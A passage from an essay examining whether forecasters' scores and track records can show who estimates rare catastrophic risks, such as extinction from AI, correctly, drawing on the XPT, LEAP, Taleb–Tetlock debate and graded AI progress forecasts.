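Both measures are worthwhile even if AI poses no risk of extinction, but the better choice changes when *p* passes about 0.44%. A government that always chooses the measure with the larger ordinary benefits acts as if *p* were below that figure.

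The same is true of measures that it turns down. A measure that costs $10 billion, has $4 billion of ordinary benefits and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.6%. That threshold lies between the superforecasters' median and the experts' higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor could reject such a measure without estimating *p* if they thought it would raise the risk, as they think restrictions on AI development would. But if they agreed that it would remove 1% of the risk, and rejected it only because it cost too much, they would be treating *p* as less than 0.6%.

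## Whether scores can expose errors about rare events

The choice between pandemic preparation and network protection depended on whether the chance of extinction from AI is above about 0.44%, and the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts fell on opposite sides of that threshold. Knowing which forecasters get small probabilities right would help, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that past scores cannot show this. A forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million might still have a better record than one who estimates them correctly, because she is slightly better at everyday questions.

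*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which the forecaster who is worse at predicting rare events gets the better average score. Half of 100 questions are about events with a 50% chance, and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions, so her average Brier score is about 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but improves her score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Her average is about 0.1, which looks better because lower Brier scores are better. Scoring the rare questions separately may not solve the problem, since Narayanan and Kapoor have a thought experiment in which it remains even when neither forecaster has an advantage on ordinary questions.

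### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that if F and G answer different sets of questions, each must answer about a hundred million before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

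A footnote gives the reasoning. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of all events. Suppose one of these events has a true probability of 0.1%, and F assigns it 0.1% while G assigns it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by 0.009. If it does happen, G's is better by 2.3, but this is rare enough that F still gains about 0.007 on average. F's average gain is about 0.0025 over the events on which they differ, and about 0.000025 over all events.

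Luck affects the scores much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so a score typically differs from its long-run average by about 0.3. Averaging over *N* questions divides that difference by the square root of *N*. After a hundred million questions, luck still moves the average by about 0.00003, roughly as much as F's advantage. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is only about 0.0000003, and it takes about a trillion questions to reduce the effect of luck to that size.

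If G's minimum is ε instead of 1%, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the number by ten thousand for the logarithmic score and by a million for the Brier score.

The critics' figures are only orders of magnitude and are, if anything, too low for the situation the critics describe. A more exact calculation, which is not in the essay, gives about two billion questions for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

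### What happens when both answer the same questions

Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, which they admit people could quibble with, matter a great deal. Much of the luck in their example comes from giving F and G different questions. A tournament can avoid this by comparing two forecasters only on questions that both have answered. F and G would then have identical scores on 99% of the questions, so luck on those questions would cancel out.

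Only the first row of this table comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. The other two come from redoing their calculation with different assumptions.

| Questions that F and G answer | Needed under the logarithmic score | Needed under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
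| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1% | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

The Brier score needs far more questions than the logarithmic score in the first row, but not in the other two. When the forecasters answer the same questions, nearly all the remaining luck comes from whether a few rare events happen, which affects both scores similarly. In the last row, about five of the 1,000 events would happen.

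G's error is also much smaller than the one that worries the critics. The events on which she differs from F have an average true probability of 0.5%, so her 1% is typically too high by a factor of about two. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million is too high by a factor of 10,000, and that error is easier to detect.

### A test with 299 events

The simplest check is to count how many of the predicted events happen, which requires no second forecaster or scoring rule. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 299 independent events. If she is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none happens is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if none happens, her estimate fails at the 5% level, a common standard in statistics. Fewer than one in 20 accurate forecasters would fail this test by chance.

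The same arithmetic gives the number of events needed to reject other estimates, including the XPT medians for extinction from AI:

| Probability given to each event | Independent events needed, if none happens |
|---|---|
| 3% (XPT AI experts) | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. A few hundred suitable questions would expose someone who gives 1% to every nearly impossible event. But the result would not reveal the correct probability. If none of the 299 events happened, their true chance could still be 0.5% or one in a billion.

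The critics have a stronger case about catastrophes, because nobody has hundreds of independent catastrophe questions. A researcher could write 299 questions about AI disasters by varying the country, the year and the cause, but many of the answers would depend on whether very capable systems arrive and whether people can control them. In the extreme case, all 299 disasters would happen if one underlying event occurred, and none would happen otherwise. If that event had a 1% chance, 1% would be the right forecast for every question, but there would be a 99% chance that none of the disasters happened, so the list would provide no more evidence than a single question.

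Seismologists have many more cases to work with. They can divide a forecast into bins, such as small areas of a map, and give each a probability of an earthquake. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated between 2,000 and 20,000 bins, each with a true probability of 0.1%, to see how often different scores could distinguish between forecasts. That means only two expected earthquakes in the smallest simulation and 20 in the largest. The paper recommends checking, before looking at any results, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. The XPT's two medians for extinction from AI would fail such a check, because they concern a single question.

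### When the wrong forecaster has the better record

A short record can also reward someone who underestimates a risk. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year, and another says 0.1%. The chance of a decade without a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In any such decade, the second forecaster gets the better score under both rules, although her estimate is 20 times too low.

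The first forecaster moves ahead once a disaster happens. Under the logarithmic score, she needs 35 years to be more likely than not to be ahead, and 149 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Asking about 15 kinds of disaster at once, each with a 2% chance, would shorten the 149 years to about ten, but only if the disasters are independent, with no shared cause.

This is a problem for anyone who prefers the superforecasters' low estimates because of their records. People who assume that little will change forecast well in quiet years, so part of a good record could come from that assumption. The record would look the same whether the disasters were nearly impossible or had not happened yet.

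After a disaster, people often make the opposite mistake and look for whoever predicted it, as some did when Russia invaded Ukraine. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only when an extreme event has happened makes even the most skillful ones seem to fail and gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate.

Which forecast scores better also depends on the scoring rule. *The problem with the Brier score* compares two wrong forecasts, 0% and 25%, for an event with a true chance of 10%. The expected Brier score is 0.10 for the first and about 0.11 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible comes out ahead. Under the logarithmic score, the 25% forecast does far better, because a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

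Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages high estimates of AI risk. They say a forecaster who is unsure of the probability should rationally choose the higher end of her range. But they note in another footnote that the score rewards her for reporting the average of her range. The average can be well above the middle value, but it is also the figure to use in a decision, as with the policymaker's weighted average. And if she expects people to judge her after ten years, she may be more tempted to go too low, since a low estimate will probably go unpenalized.

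### Taleb and Tetlock on fat-tailed harms

In 2022 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme events, and two colleagues criticized the use of forecasting tournaments for such events. They called the superforecasting program a "masquerade" because, in their view, it presented contests over yes-or-no questions as a way to assess catastrophes. They were concerned with fat-tailed harms, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous cases can account for most of the damage.

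Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the program was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to assess catastrophes. IARPA had deliberately left out very unlikely events. They compared dismissing the program to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still cannot see predators miles away.

They also conceded that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested whether the methods could produce teams that were good at forecasting such events, and neither side knew how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping. These concessions, from people who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, seriously limit any argument that uses the project's results to support an estimate of 0.38%.

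Tetlock and colleagues also report their critics' argument that it may take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated, and that even then there would be only one run of history to judge by. They reply that the critics need probabilities too. Taleb's group accepts that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, but dismissing one requires judging it too improbable, even if nobody writes down a number. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

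They suggest that forecasters try to separate real threats from false alarms, and that policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In a hypothetical example based loosely on tournament results, a government that wants to detect half of the real threats has to act on 16% of the false ones if it uses superforecasters, and 31% if it uses ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of real threats, it would have to act on 90% of the false ones even with superforecasters, whose greater skill helps much less at that level.

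Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of crossing a threshold is different from the harm to expect beyond it. Let *P*ₖ be the probability that deaths exceed some number *K*. The contribution of those cases to expected deaths is

*G*ₖ = *K* × *P*ₖ + ∫ *P*ₓ d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upward.

The first term is exactly *K* deaths for each case beyond the threshold. The second adds the deaths above *K*, and it can be much larger than the first when the harm is fat-tailed.

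Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills more than a million people. If the probability of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the cube of that toll, such epidemics kill 1.5 million people on average, and the expected number of deaths is 15,000 a year. If it is inversely proportional to the square root instead, the average is about 178 million, even with deaths capped at a world population of eight billion, and the expected number is about 1.8 million a year. A forecaster who says 1% is exactly right in both cases and would receive the same score.

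Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in an event's probability can become a huge error in its estimated size. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, halving the probability quadruples the toll. They doubt that refining a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter to anyone. They want decisions based on the whole distribution of possible harms, especially the shape of its tail.

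Someone who forecasts the whole distribution would give a government more of the information it needs, but her scores could not show that she had the tail right. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and neither can several such rules used together. The paper therefore calls for other tools. Models of extreme events also usually need data on earlier large events, which nobody has for AI.

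Each side also asked the other for a track record. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb's group to be open about the results of their strategies for insuring investors against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues called it unscientific to judge a mathematical claim by one trading record, which could hide the risks at issue. But they also asked why superforecasters were not rich if they were so good. Judging forecasters by their wealth has the same weakness when the subject is rare events.

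Taleb's objection matters most for AI questions with no upper limit on the harm. Losses "above $100 billion" could range from a very bad year for insurers to the end of the world economy. Human extinction has a fixed death toll, so a yes-or-no forecast leaves out much less. The difficulty with extinction forecasts, as Tetlock and colleagues concede, is that nobody knows whether forecasting skill extends to probabilities that small.

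### How the question changes the number

The method a forecaster uses to come up with a small probability can greatly change the number that is later scored. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. The median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 5% from any cause. These figures were close to what the superforecasters and experts had said after months of work.

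The researchers then gave the same people examples of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median estimate for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause to 1 in 15 million. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before, although nobody had told the participants anything new about AI.

This does not show that the lower figure is better. The examples may have helped people understand small numbers, or suggested that a small number was expected. When the researchers later removed the least likely examples, several participants just chose the lowest probability on the list. Karger was unsure whether those people were badly calibrated or only wanted to say the risk was very low.

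The second survey also asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages, so its result cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format. Format alone can mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends against comparing risks as "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because some readers think the larger number means a greater risk. For probabilities below 1%, it suggests that frequencies may be clearer than percentages with decimals. The XPT medians could be written as 38 in 10,000 and 300 in 10,000, which are easy to compare.

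When Karger spoke in September 2024, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. These groups may be harder to influence, since many of their members had already thought about the subject and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But an effect a thousandth as large would still change their estimates by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians. Without that test, nobody can say how much of a figure such as 0.38% comes from the forecaster's reasons and how much from the way the organizers asked.

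Researchers can at least test the methods on rare events whose frequencies they know. Karger did this with his interviewer, asking her for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. This was a single example, and he did not claim that such comparisons help on average. A larger experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but it had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

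Karger hopes to work up gradually from such questions to harder ones. A forecaster might begin with deaths from lightning this year and then estimate the chance that a random person will die from lightning in 50 years, where past data are still relevant but new technology could change the answer. Even so, he calls the leap from events with known frequencies to extinction from AI "very hard to understand". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Experiments with lightning and wasps could correct a forecaster who cannot tell 1% from one in a million, but she would not learn from them which is closer to the risk from AI.

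## Forecasters' record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting earlier AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. Several large sets of AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, and some of the forecasters also estimated the risk of extinction. Most of the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. But "AI 2027", the best-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated progress in 2025.

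### The XPT three years later

The XPT asked about the near future as well as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

Four of the AI results surprised both superforecasters and experts. Three were scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the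 largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they were not independent. If they had been, the four together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they amounted to one surprise, it was only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI progress.

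Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

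Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI specialists' better forecasts may therefore come partly from a general optimism about the technology they study.

Superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted the AI benchmarks very poorly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation,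 but even that did not clearly beat extending the trend.

Participants also underestimated spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their answers about the cost of training a leading model with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization. The superforecasters put current spending at $35 million, while the XPT's experts and Epoch both put it at $60 million. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch estimated 34% to 91.4%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year raises spending by about 70%, while growth of 34% more than quadruples it.

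### Were the more accurate people more worried?

The XPT's organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent pattern in the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

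This result removes one argument for the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor said they would choose the superforecasters' estimates over the experts' if they had to rely on one of them, but the resolved XPT questions don't support that preference, or a preference for the experts' 3%.

The test was too weak to show that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. The main weakness was the scores rather than the number of participants, since with 169 people a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. Luck strongly affects a score on 38 questions, especially when several of them depend on the same trend, and this makes real relationships look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.4 between skill and estimates of risk would appear in the data as only 0.2.

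The overall score also mixes subjects. Someone who knew a lot about AI but little about hydrogen could have an average score, and the analysis would then treat her view of AI risk as an average forecaster's. A score on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but luck would affect it even more. Nearly everyone in the tournament was also already a superforecaster or an expert, and it is hard to find out what ability is related to by studying people with similar abilities. In the same way, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and success.

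The Forecasting Research Institute draws a suitably cautious conclusion, that short-term accuracy provides "limited evidence" so far about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because it surveys the same people about AI every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, so a typical LEAP expert does not necessarily build AI systems.

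Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, but a few early answers are available. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than predicted. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published in 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

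One reader noted that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than they had combined. Luck matters with so few problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would solve at least five about one time in six. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, but this result alone is weak evidence that the experts are five years behind.

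Another LEAP question uses a measure from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median will be right only if the record rises by less than 10% over the rest of 2026.

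A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so one or two low medians do not show bias. LEAP's early results err in the same direction as the XPT's, which is stronger evidence of bias. LEAP's panelists have also raised their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

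Superforecasters were less cautious about AI's progress in forecasting. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same kinds of questions. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, earlier than the other groups did. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report differed greatly from the Institute's summary.

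Extrapolating in a straight line gave an even earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081, with AI improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate AI would close the gap in about 15 months, and the Institute projected a tie in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. By the summer of 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie. Metaculus had a slightly different result in September. Its professional forecasters still beat the AI systems in its tournament, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The superforecasters' forecast may still prove right, since a tie would not mean that AI had outperformed them.

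### Metaculus and other early forecasts

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks but overestimate other indicators, such as growth in computing power. There were few questions of each type, so this pattern is only suggestive.

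*AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, discusses forecasts he had commissioned from another platform, Hypermind, of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In the first year, scores reached levels that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt says that he and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress. He responded by publishing his own forecasts for the following year so that other people could check them.

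The predicted date of human-level AI has moved even more, although nobody can score those forecasts yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that forecasts using Metaculus's definitions have gone from about 50 years away to about five. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year. People who revise a date by decades cannot have known much about it before, even if the revision was a sensible response to new evidence, and they may not know much more now.

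Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They also warn that benchmarks become less useful when models come close to perfect scores or have already seen the questions in training. A model that has seen the questions will score higher than its ability warrants, so some of the progress that surprised forecasters may have been smaller than it looked.

### A forecast that was too fast

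AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems automate computer programming and then rapidly improve themselves to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

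AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, were roughly right, though some were easy predictions.

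The grade depends on choices such as how to weight the predictions and which baseline to use. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep computing power from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's measure was 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

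The scenario was especially inaccurate about how much AI speeds up software research, partly because the authors had misjudged the starting point. After they released it, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025, so there seemed to have been no progress by the end of 2025 when measured against the original scenario. The AI Futures Project later commented that this grade was "arguably" too harsh.

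Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast using a method that made it look worse, and they published a spreadsheet of every prediction. They calculated that at 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

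Respondents to a broader survey about AI progress in 2025 also erred in both directions. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
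|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI Digest survey: leading AI companies' combined revenue, 2025 | About half the actual figure | | Too low |

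Someone who always expected faster progress than the forecasters did would have been right about LiveCodeBench and wrong about SWE-bench. Forecasts for METR's measure are much further apart. A typical version of AI 2027's model predicts that by the end of 2026 an AI system will complete tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three work weeks, 80% of the time. The median LEAP expert predicted 3.4 hours. To reach 120 hours by December, the record would have to double about every six weeks from the Mythos result in May. The experts' forecast is probably too low and AI 2027's is probably far too high, although METR may struggle to measure such long tasks.

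### What errors about progress say about danger

Hickman argues in her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people deserve less trust if AI progress keeps surprising them. This is reasonable for forecasts of progress, since someone whose forecasts have been too low four times should expect the next one to be too low unless she changes her method. But the rule should also count cases where progress was slower than forecast, which would reduce trust in AI 2027 somewhat. It should also account for how surprised people were, so an expert who gave the MMLU result a 25% chance should lose much less trust than a superforecaster who gave it 7.2%.

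How far the rule applies to forecasts of extinction depends on the forecaster's reasons. Suppose two people put the risk at 0.4%. One thinks very powerful AI is unlikely this century. The other expects it by 2040 but thinks people will keep control of it. The benchmark results count against the first person's estimate but are hardly a test of the second person's.

The XPT's follow-up survey shows that the disagreement is not mainly about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. When forecasters assumed it would exist by 2070, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median was 1%, still lower than the experts' median of 2% without it.

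A similar calculation is possible with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from LEAP, whose experts gave median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats slow progress as the only alternative would estimate the overall risk at 3.6%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% after seeing the latest benchmarks, her estimate becomes 6.8%. Her estimate of the risk rises substantially but less than doubles, even though her probability of rapid progress has tripled.

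LEAP cannot supply the weights for this calculation as directly as its reports suggest. Its panelists predict what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario in December 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute has reported their answers as probabilities. A critic's post points out that these are different quantities and calls this "a major flaw" in the survey. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure, so a reader cannot tell from the answer how likely either person thinks slow progress is.

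Surprising progress can lower one person's estimate of AI risk and raise another's. Someone who thought in 2022 that any AI capable of winning Olympiad gold would be able to escape human control has now seen one win gold without a catastrophe. She may have been right about how fast AI would improve but overestimated how dangerous a given level of ability would be, which is a reason to worry less. Someone who expected to have decades to develop safeguards now has reason to worry more.

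The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the LEAP panelists who have been most accurate on questions such as the LiveCodeBench question and see what they believe about other topics. This would avoid the XPT's problem of judging AI forecasters partly by their views on hydrogen. The assessment would also have to include questions about harm, but even LEAP's question about a much smaller AI-driven disaster runs until 2050.

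The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have a much stronger claim to understand the pace of AI, but the two groups will still disagree about whether such a system would kill people.

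## Whether skill on questions that resolve carries over to catastrophe

The XPT's 38 resolved questions did not show whose estimates for 2100 to believe. Many people would still give a superforecaster's p(doom) more weight than a stranger's. They reason that because her probabilities have matched the outcomes on questions such as elections and wars in the coming year, her estimate on a very different kind of question deserves weight too.

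This inference assumes that whatever made her accurate on the first kind of question also works on the second. Its conclusion could be the modest one that her estimate is probably better than the stranger's, or the more ambitious one that it is close enough to the truth to use in a decision. The ambitious conclusion doesn't follow from the modest one, because someone could be the best of a hundred people at guessing how many stars a distant galaxy contains and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

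### A calibrated record can contain a bad forecast

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so no single forecast can have it. Suppose a forecaster gave 200 events a 20% chance each, and 40 of them happened. If she then gives extinction from AI a 20% chance, her record will be 40 or 41 out of 201, which is excellent either way, even if the true chance of extinction was one in a million.

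Her record could also hide errors that cancel out:

| Events to which she gave 20% | Number | Happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of government | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Outbreaks of war | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| **All** | **200** | **40** | **20%** |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of many possible wars and to an equal number of possible changes of government, and 10% of the wars and 30% of the changes of government happen. She is perfectly calibrated overall, but her forecasts are too high for wars and too low for changes of government. If she also gives extinction from AI a 20% chance, a reader who thinks it is more like a war should lower that to about 10%, and one who thinks it is more like a change of government should raise it to about 30%. Her record doesn't show which comparison is right.

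In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the lack of a reference class is a problem for the person judging a forecaster as well as for the forecaster. But every forecast is new in some respect, and people still trust a forecaster's record on past wars even though the next war will be different. The relevance of a forecaster's record to catastrophe depends on how quickly skill declines as the questions change.

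### Reasons to expect some transfer

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tended to stay accurate from year to year on subjects as different as elections, nuclear tests and disease outbreaks. They started from base rates (how often similar things had happened before), updated their forecasts often and were open to evidence against their views, and none of these habits is specific to geopolitics.

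AI systems provide newer evidence that forecasting is a general skill. Several companies now build AI systems specifically to make forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialized systems. So most forecasting ability seems to come from general skill at reasoning and research.

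A forecaster with these habits should also be less likely to give inconsistent estimates of extinction risk for 2050 and 2100, or to overlook a way extinction could happen. Parts of the problem, such as whether governments will restrict AI companies, resemble ordinary political forecasting questions.

How far a forecaster's skill on questions that resolve carries over to catastrophe depends on the correlation between skill on the two kinds of question. If that correlation is *r*, a forecaster who is two standard deviations better than average on the first kind should, on average, be 2*r* standard deviations better on the second. The Good Judgment Project found a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' skill in one year and the next, which would give her an advantage of 1.3 standard deviations. If the correlation between skill on political questions and skill on extinction is only 0.1,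 her advantage shrinks to 0.2. Nobody knows the real figure, but any positive correlation would make her record some reason to prefer her estimate to a stranger's. That preference is therefore fairly safe, but it doesn't establish that her estimate is accurate, because a correlation measures only how forecasters compare with each other.

### What the tournaments left out

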